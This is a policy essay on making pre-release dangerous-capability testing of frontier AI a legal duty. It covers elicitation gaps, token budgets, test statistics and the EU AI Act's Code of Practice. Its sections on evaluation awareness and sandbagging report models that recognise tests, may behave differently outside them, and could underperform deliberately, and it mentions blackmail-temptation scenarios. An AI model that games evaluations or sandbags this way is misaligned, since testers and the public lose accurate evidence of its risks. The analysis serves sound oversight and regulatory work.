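# Whether a legal duty to test frontier AI models before release can be fixed in rules

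## What a legal duty to test would have to settle

Pre-release testing of frontier AI models checks whether a new model could help someone cause severe harm. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build them, and many of these companies already test for dangerous capabilities under voluntary commitments. Governments are now deciding whether to make the testing compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It found that all nine include some form of risk assessment, but that they differ on which models to cover and whether an outsider must do the evaluating.

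Methods for testing frontier AI models are new and keep changing, which makes a legal duty to test hard to draft. Companies that face penalties want to know beforehand exactly what they have to do, and so do the officials who check compliance. How much of the duty lawmakers can fix in rules depends first on what a test involves.

### Inside a dangerous-capability test

Before running a dangerous-capability test, testers describe the threat: who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and at which step a model might help. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such tests, points out that the word "dangerous" is meaningless without this description, called a "threat model". For example, an explanation of how viruses replicate helps a student with homework but is useless to a weapons program that already employs virologists.

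Suppose the threat is a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but keeps failing, because experiments go wrong in ways that manuals do not cover. Testers would then need to measure how well the model troubleshoots experiments. No one can responsibly run the real experiment, so the testers write substitute tasks. They might take fifty harmless laboratory procedures, insert an error in each, and ask the model to find and fix it.

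Such stand-ins may not reliably predict performance in real situations. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on safe tasks do not always carry over, especially when a person and an AI system work together. It proposes measuring how similar the tasks are, and trusting a stand-in for less similar tasks only after it has predicted performance on more similar ones, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That is a modest bar, since a stand-in could meet it while leaving nearly three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

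The next issue is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual techniques: prompting, access to tools, scaffolding (software that lets the model work through a task in steps) and fine-tuning (further training). An attacker with enough time may try all of them, so a tester who types in each question only once is measuring a weaker ability than the attacker could draw out.

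Then someone grades the answers, and small choices about format and grading can affect the score. ProtocolQA, a public set of questions about laboratory protocols, is multiple-choice, but OpenAI made it open-ended for one of its models so that the test would be harder and more realistic. A model can gain points by guessing on multiple-choice questions but hardly any on open-ended ones, so the two scores are not comparable, even though both carry the same name. The example comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its checklist has 28 items, including the exact model version, the number of runs and the performance of human experts on the same questions. A score of 70 percent means little without some comparison with human experts.

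The final step is a judgment about risk. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward score afterward. Even so, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers elicited it poorly, or that the model's safeguards made it refuse. The developer's incentive also matters for the law. Unlike a student taking a school exam, a developer usually prefers a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to try less hard.

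### Rules, legal standards and the cost of each

A law can state a demand as a rule or as a legal standard, which Schuett and colleagues call a principle. In their example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a legal standard. (A technical standard, by contrast, is a published specification of how to measure or do something.) The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a legal standard requires afterward, when it judges whether someone's conduct was good enough.

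Timing determines who pays. Whoever writes a rule has to work out the right answer once, in advance, and that can be expensive. Under a legal standard the expense comes later and recurs. Each company has to guess what an official will find reasonable, and the official has to decide it case by case. Frequent and similar cases therefore favor rules, because the cost of working out the answer spreads over all of them. As arithmetic, a rule is cheaper when

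n × (s − r) > F

where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s and r are the costs of applying the standard and the rule to a single case, and n is the number of cases.

A speeding rule applies to millions of cases, but a rule for testing frontier models would apply to few, because only a few developers release them. Only cases that arise while the rule is still useful count. If a test protocol costs $10 million to write, saves $1 million each time a developer uses it, and goes out of date after six models, it loses $4 million. A duty to file a document by a certain date can recover its cost more easily, because it costs little to write and hardly goes out of date.

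Kaplow separated this question from how simple or complex a law is. A 300-page test protocol is a rule if lawmakers settled its content beforehand, while "test adequately" is a legal standard even though it is only two words long.

### Regulating the plan instead of the result

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, and prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the means to the firm, an idea that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace back at least to the Hammurabi Code. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, rather than dictating the firm's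 methods or results.

Food safety is their clearest case. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The firms choose the limits. The department does not approve a firm's plan beforehand, though its inspectors may read it, take their own samples and later find the firm in violation. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is looser. Firms that use large quantities must write a plan for using less, and a state-authorized planner must certify it, but the law does not require firms to follow it.

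According to Coglianese and Lazer, performance-based regulation suits an industry where the government can cheaply measure the result it wants, or at least a closely correlated proxy. Technology-based regulation suits one where firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, as seems true of frontier AI. The companies are fairly alike at any one moment, but their technology changes fast, and no one can observe the harm from a model before its release. Test scores are the available proxy, but it is unclear how closely they track harm. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that the benefits of letting firms plan are only potential, and that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve public goals unless the regulator can make them take those goals seriously.

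Schuett and colleagues reached a similar position for AI after considering each requirement separately. They would keep the duty to evaluate models abstract for now, in legislation, agency regulations and even voluntary technical standards. Their main reason is that the best way to elicit a model's capabilities can differ from one model to the next, and a developer's own staff know their model best. They already favor specific rules for reporting duties, because it is fairly clear what information a government should ask for. They expect the whole regime to become more rule-based as practices mature, but note that US nuclear regulation started with detailed rules and later moved away from them.

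Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions. One is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and another, in tension with it, is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They concede that the assumption about incentives could support either principles or rules, since a company may abuse a vague principle or game a precise rule. To address this, they recommend close oversight by regulators and outside evaluators, which works only if the regulator has people who can tell a good test from a poor one. In 2024 they described evaluation as more art than science, and a year later McCaslin and colleagues still called the science "developing".

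### Three layers of a duty to test

A law on testing can fix any of three things, and the sample clauses below show how different they are.

| What the law fixes | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| The act | "Before releasing a covered model, the developer shall test whether it can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and shall file the result with the agency." |
| The method | "The developer shall carry out this test by the protocol in Annex A." |
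| The pass criterion | "The developer shall not release a model that scores above 60 percent on the Annex A test." |

The layers correspond roughly to planning, acting and output in Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, except that a score is only a proxy for harm.

Schuett and colleagues offer a clause much like the first one as an example of a rule, but it is only partly a rule. An official can see whether a result arrived before release, but a developer that asked its model three questions has, on a literal reading, tested it. The second clause closes that gap, though it also locks in one way of eliciting the model's abilities. The third clause depends on the second, because a developer could get below 60 percent by making less effort unless the law also specifies the questions, the tools and the number of attempts. Lawmakers could, however, prescribe a method without a pass criterion, by requiring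 the protocol and the filing and leaving the decision on release to the company.

### What else the duty has to pin down, and a test for it

A clause in the duty is definite enough to work as a rule if two competent inspectors, given the same file, would agree on whether the developer met it, even if one is convinced that frontier AI could soon kill millions of people and the other is convinced that such fears are overblown. Even if its drafters call it a rule, a clause is a legal standard if the answer depends on how worried the inspector is.

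A clause can pass this test and still cover the wrong developers or models. Laws commonly decide which to cover by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26. Both inspectors can check such a number, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, which it cannot do for capabilities that emerge unpredictably during training. But compute is only a proxy for capability, as Schuett and colleagues note, and capability is only a proxy for risk. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A duty that began at 10^26 would have been definite but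 would have missed those models. Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for limits on development. But it does not measure what the second stage adds, and that is where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

The law also has to name the risks. All the US state bills in CSIS's comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. The EU adds wider harms such as large-scale manipulation. A list like this settles which subjects a developer must address but not the threat model, so the two inspectors could easily differ on whether testing a model on simple, known software flaws counts as testing for "cyberattacks".

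The law would also have to specify which version of the model is tested. Developers often have one version with safeguards and one without, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around the safeguards. The law would have to specify when testing happens, whether during training, before the company's own staff use the model, or before the public does. It would also have to set the time between the result and the release, since McCaslin and colleagues describe testers working under intense commercial pressure. Inspectors can verify versions and dates from records. They can also verify whether the developer, a private evaluator or a government agency ran the test, provided the law defines "independent" by something checkable, such as ownership or payment.

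Deciding whether a developer has tested enough is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies, partly on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what a real attacker would attempt. One developer scored 50 percent on this criterion. It had written that it would "seek to equip the model" with suitable tools, which the assessors read as an intention rather than a commitment, and it gave no argument that its effort was enough. Our two inspectors would probably disagree about such a file, because how much effort is enough depends on how determined an attacker each imagines.

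An inspector using the STREAM checklist can see whether a report gives the number of runs, but has to judge whether it describes the elicitation "in sufficient detail". The checklist covers only the reporting of a test, so a developer could satisfy every item that requires no judgment and still have run a weak test.

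## What capability tests have missed

Even when a developer reports a test completely, readers can't tell how much the test missed. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do when someone tries harder or uses better methods. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best possible method. Studies compare one level of effort with a higher one, so the gap they find is usually a minimum.

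### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate. They ran no experiments of their own. They collected published results on techniques that people apply to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, putting solved examples in the prompt, or generating a hundred answers and submitting the best one. The results came from many different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), so they converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a plain model trained with compute C′, the gain is

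C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the compute.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, that would be less than $500,000. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

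Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. A model that has learned to use a calculator is better at arithmetic but probably no better at planning an experiment. Still, the researchers thought the gains large enough to justify a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous.

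The nonprofit evaluator METR (2024) gave 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions, to agents built on GPT-4. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take one action after another, such as running a command. In a simple agent, the raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30 percent. METR's staff then raised the score to 38 percent with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, but the increase was not statistically significant.

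A tester who evaluates a half-finished model can miss most of its ability, but METR found it hard to improve the model much once the developer had trained it well. However, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The choice of agent program could easily lower the score, as two existing open-source programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

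Elicitation takes skill that is hard to write down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, drew up a checklist for its own staff in 2025. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the work "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It treats the more intuitive items on the checklist as evolving norms.

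### How much a larger budget changes the score

Agents read and produce text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the tokens per task to save money. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task in its 2024 experiment, and its agents had stopped improving by that point. This no longer held for hacking tasks by March 2026, when AISI and the security company Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a difference that could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

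AISI's researchers then checked whether the same was true in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same agent program throughout. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it was told after each answer whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it was not. The table compares the usual budget in published tests with the larger one in this study.

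| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
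| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error nearly as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath part had only 12 tasks. Testers already use large token budgets on the two software benchmarks, which leaves less undetected capability to find. More tokens did not help on HealthBench. In AISI's data on 71 hacking tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues reused, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

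Scores also depend on how testers divide the token budget. Splitting the same number of tokens into ten short runs, and counting a task as solved if any run solved it, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newest models did worse. A protocol that reveals one model's ability can therefore understate another's, which supports Schuett and colleagues' advice to keep the duty to evaluate abstract for now.

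A cap on the tokens a model can use in a test cuts off the longest tasks first. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured this effect using a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Long tasks like this probably resemble a serious attack more closely than short ones do, so a tight budget hides the results that matter most. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget misses more with each generation.

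This pattern has exceptions. AISI noted that METR's results on software engineering may not show the same continued gains. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, by May 2026 two new models had succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens each. A larger budget could add little there, because the tasks had become too easy.

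Outside testers also have a problem with access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that stopped it from answering some prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between counting a blocked prompt as a failure and passing it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, which were mostly ordinary benchmarks. The share would presumably be much higher for questions about weapons, since filters exist to block them.

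### Models that recognize a test

More effort does not solve every problem, because models can often tell a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness. Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reached up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

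Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They also found a flaw in the earlier method. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change which model ranks first. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but all the models did far better than chance. However, these models were asked directly, and they might notice less when nobody asks.

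Developers' own reports give some evidence of what models notice without being asked. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each model, which describes its tests. The October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), left out the full results of scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or worse. The model had often said that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in a real situation of that kind. Anthropic would still have complied with a law that required only testing.

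Estimates from 2026 of how often models suspect they are being tested vary with the method. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one evaluation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's researchers examined that model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. These figures come from different tests and do not form a trend, but they suggest that counting only what a model writes gives too low a figure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real usage, and that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

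If a model can tell that it is being tested, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 99 of 100 test conversations. If it recognized these as tests, it might refuse less often outside them. A worrying result can also mislead, since a model may behave badly in what it takes for a harmless simulation. But a developer has a reason to investigate a worrying result, whereas a reassuring one is a reason to stop.

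It is unclear how often recognizing a test changes a model's results. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often in runs where they mentioned being tested, but this is only a correlation. In a capability test, a refusal can look like an inability. Models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings in late 2025, models could sandbag when prompted, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Most of the evidence from system cards concerns how models behave rather than what they can do, so test recognition is a better-established problem for tests of behavior than for tests of weapons knowledge.

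*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that different benchmarks measure different forms of test recognition. If a lawmaker asked developers to show that their models do not recognize the required tests, no single number could certify this. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* examines whether oversight of AI systems in general would remain effective as they become more capable, and what could weaken it.

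### Two calculations on repeated attempts

Some of what tests miss is a matter of simple probability. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18 percent in ten attempts and 87 percent in a hundred. An attacker who can try a hundred times will therefore probably get what he wants from a model whose tester reported a success rate of 2 percent.

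The formula overstates the danger when attempts are not independent. If a model always solves 2 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 98, its average is also 2 percent, but further attempts add nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with a 42 percent chance of answering each question correctly would solve almost 100 percent of them within ten independent attempts, but McFadyen and colleagues measured 61 percent. Part of the difference arose because they gave each attempt only a tenth of the tokens, but much of it is probably due to some questions being beyond the models' ability. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked. That is easy when a program either breaks into a computer or fails, but much harder for a laboratory protocol that takes weeks to try.

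The other calculation concerns a test that finds nothing. Suppose a model fails in all 60 of 60 independent trials. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

which is about 5 percent. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.) So 60 failures in a row do not rule out the model with the 2 percent success rate. That model would fail all 60 trials about 30 percent of the time.

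More trials are affordable. Bringing the upper bound on a model's success rate down to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. At AISI's average cost of around $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, that is about $3,000 for one hacking task and $210,000 for all 71. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the bound holds only for the prompt, tools and budget that the tester used, so a model that fails 300 times with a poor agent program could still succeed on its first attempt with a good one.

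### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one method that elicits it, but to show that the model lacks the ability, the tester would have to know that no method works, including methods nobody has invented yet. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the worst behavior testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Some developers accept this too. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

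A success can mislead too, if the model guessed or the task was a poor stand-in for the real one. But a tester can examine how a model achieved a surprising success, while a failure often leaves nothing to examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk.

Ordinary benchmarks measure average performance over many tasks, but questions about dangerous capabilities concern the best a model can do with ample resources. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a few long attempts can be more informative for such questions, with a person stepping in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA. This help is difficult to prescribe in advance because the tester has to decide during the run which obstacles are irrelevant.

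How weak the evidence is depends on the test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test finds nothing. If the test would have found the ability 70 percent of the time (as 60 trials would for a model with a 2 percent success rate), the official should now put the chance at about 23 percent. If it would have found the ability only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 44 percent. In general, with a starting probability p and a detection rate d, the new probability is

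p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

provided the test never finds an ability that is not there. The two developers would file the same result, "no dangerous capability found", and only a description of their effort would let the official tell them apart. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examined how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the same point: a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the tester elicited them is only a claim about one test set-up.

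None of this is evidence that a given model has a dangerous hidden capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which takes catastrophic risks seriously, says that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that such a capability exists. A search that finds nothing should lower an official's estimate of the chance that the model has one, whether by a little or a lot, and never raise it.

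### Whether a required test would give false assurance

These findings support an objection to any mandate. If the law requires a test, a company can say that its model passed, and many people will take that to mean the government considers the model safe. Customers may then drop precautions, and officials may turn to other matters. If the test was weak, the public could be worse off than with no test. Developers would have little reason to improve it, since a stronger test can only reveal more problems with their models. And if the law fixed the protocol, a pass would become a less reliable sign of safety with each generation, because newer models gain more from budgets larger than the test allows and are better at recognizing that they are being tested.

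The objection is right about a test that ends in a certificate, but it is much weaker against a floor, meaning a minimum amount of testing required of every developer, combined with a duty to disclose how much effort went into it. A floor catches abilities that are easy to find, which are also the ones most potential attackers could use. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets show what people with few resources could do with a model. A developer that released a model untested might miss an ability that an amateur could bring out in an afternoon.

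Inconclusive test results can also lead to caution rather than false assurance. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. But these developers were acting under their own voluntary frameworks, so their response is weak evidence of what a reluctant company would do with the same result.

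A law can also define precisely what testers must disclose. AISI asks testers to report limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too early. Inspectors could check these limits from logs, along with whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by subtracting the score at half the token budget from the score at the full budget and dividing by log₁₀ 2, which gives the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 point. A model that scores 30 percent with 25 million tokens and 33 percent with 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, well above that threshold.

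It would be reasonable to require developers to report this number, but much harder to make them keep testing until it falls below 1 point, since none of the ten models in AISI's hacking tests reached that level with 50 million tokens. A flat curve can also mislead. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, yet splitting the budget into ten separate runs raised the share of tasks on which a model did better than the median from 50 to 78 percent. Writing a fixed budget into the law would be worse still. METR's 500,000 tokens would have been a generous figure for a drafter to copy in 2024, but by 2026 AISI was using a hundred times as many on its hacking tasks and still seeing gains.

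Even full disclosure does not fully answer the objection. A log records how many attempts the tester made, but not whether the model would have acted differently outside a test. It also cannot cover a threat that nobody thought to test, or an ability that the model gains from new tools after release. A law that requires a minimum amount of testing should therefore avoid words such as "passed" and "safe", and should not let a developer cite a negative result as proof that it took enough care. The developer could still file a narrower statement that inspectors could check, for example that it did not find the tested ability in 300 attempts per task with 50 million tokens each.

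## The EU AI Act requires evaluation and leaves the method to a code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties, including testing, on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread harm widely across the EU. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these companies to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect "the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

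Article 55 therefore makes evaluation compulsory, and an inspector can check whether the documents exist. It leaves the method open, naming no protocol or score and not requiring an outside tester. Protocols must be standardized and also reflect the state of the art, and it is hard to meet both requirements because many testers need time to agree on a standard, while the state of the art is whatever the best testers have just worked out.

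### Which models the duty covers, and who enforces it

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company can try to rebut this by submitting arguments to the European Commission that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not pose such a risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified to it. The compute threshold thus settles most cases, and the Commission's discretion over the rest offers some protection against a highly capable model that took little compute to train.

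The duty applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that the office can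 make a company take a model off the market.

The power to evaluate a model directly may matter more than the fine. If a developer reports finding no dangerous capability, the AI Office can run its own test instead of guessing from the report how hard the developer looked.

### When tests are due

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the method. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its part on safety applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described that part as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints it with a statement by the lead drafters.

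A company that follows the code must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it places a model on the market. During development it runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it chooses itself and may define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. These tests need not meet the code's quality requirements. Some changes after release require another full assessment.

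The company must test the model before release and give the AI Office a report on it by the time of release, but it does not have to wait for anyone's approval. The report can come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed test results.

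The report has to describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how they scored the results and how these compare with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If refusals or software bugs spoiled 10 percent of the runs, five random samples would include none of the spoiled runs 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance of missing them all falls to about half a percent.

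The code also requires the company to write a pass criterion of a kind. For each main risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains which tiers it would accept. It then adds a safety margin to allow for errors such as poor elicitation, and may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. An inspector can confirm that the tiers exist and are measurable. The code also requires the margin to be "appropriate", and an inspector's judgment of that depends on how worried they are about the risk.

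### Elicitation, time and access

The Safety and Security chapter requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. Testers must reduce the risk of missing an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match what a relevant attacker could do to draw out the model's abilities, and give the model the kind of tools and scaffolding it will have in real use.

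The code's glossary makes this more demanding but hardly more definite. It defines "best practice" as what companies with such models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". To find a violation, an inspector would have to establish what the most advanced elicitation was on the day of the test and show that the company fell short of it. AISI staff describe the work as partly a craft, so two competent inspectors could easily disagree.

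The code's drafters were more precise elsewhere in the same chapter. Its rules on protecting models from theft describe one type of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The code has no comparable definition of the attacker for elicitation, and the company describes that attacker in its own risk scenarios. If the code used the same €1 million figure for elicitation, the money would buy roughly 100,000 runs at AISI's average cost of about $10 a run. A real attacker would spend much of the money on other things, but inspectors could at least compare a tester's budget with that number.

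The code is more specific about evaluators' qualifications, access and resources. It lists indicative qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal activity. They should also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. These provisions address several problems described by AISI and by McCaslin and colleagues.

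Under the code, evaluators should also have enough time. It gives at least 20 business days only as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company that gave its testers ten days could still argue that ten were enough for a familiar method. A fixed minimum of 20 days would rule out that argument.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

The first draft of the code asked companies for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the draft named the AI Office as one possible tester. In addition to the company's own evaluations, the final text requires evaluations by "independent external" evaluators, with two exceptions. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions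 free from the company's control. The definition leaves open whether a fee from the company creates financial dependence.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, which the code calls the safe reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on all the lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

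The score comparison is close to a rule. If the code named the benchmarks and the margin, two inspectors would nearly always agree on the result. However, the company selects the benchmarks, and it may disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. An inspector who fears a catastrophe will consider a two-point gain on a virology benchmark more material than an inspector who does not. Lightweight benchmarks also make the exception easier to claim, because they leave little room for long attempts. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so one could tie with its predecessor on a short test and do considerably better in a long attack.

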